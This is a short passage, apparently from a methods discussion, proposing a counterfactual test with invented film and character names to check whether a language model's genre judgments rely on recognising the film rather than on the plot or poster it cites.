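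A self-report could include a third answer, the genres the model would give from the list alone, but checking it would reveal only default guesses. To detect knowledge that depends on recognizing the film or the apple, the experimenter can keep the evidence the same and change what the model recognizes, as Nemitz and colleagues did by comparing apples with pentagons. In the film task, the experimenter could compare the original summary and poster with a version that uses invented names for the film and its characters. If the model's genre answers change although the story and artwork stay the same, the model was probably relying on what it knew about the film, and a report that credits only the plot or the poster is incomplete.
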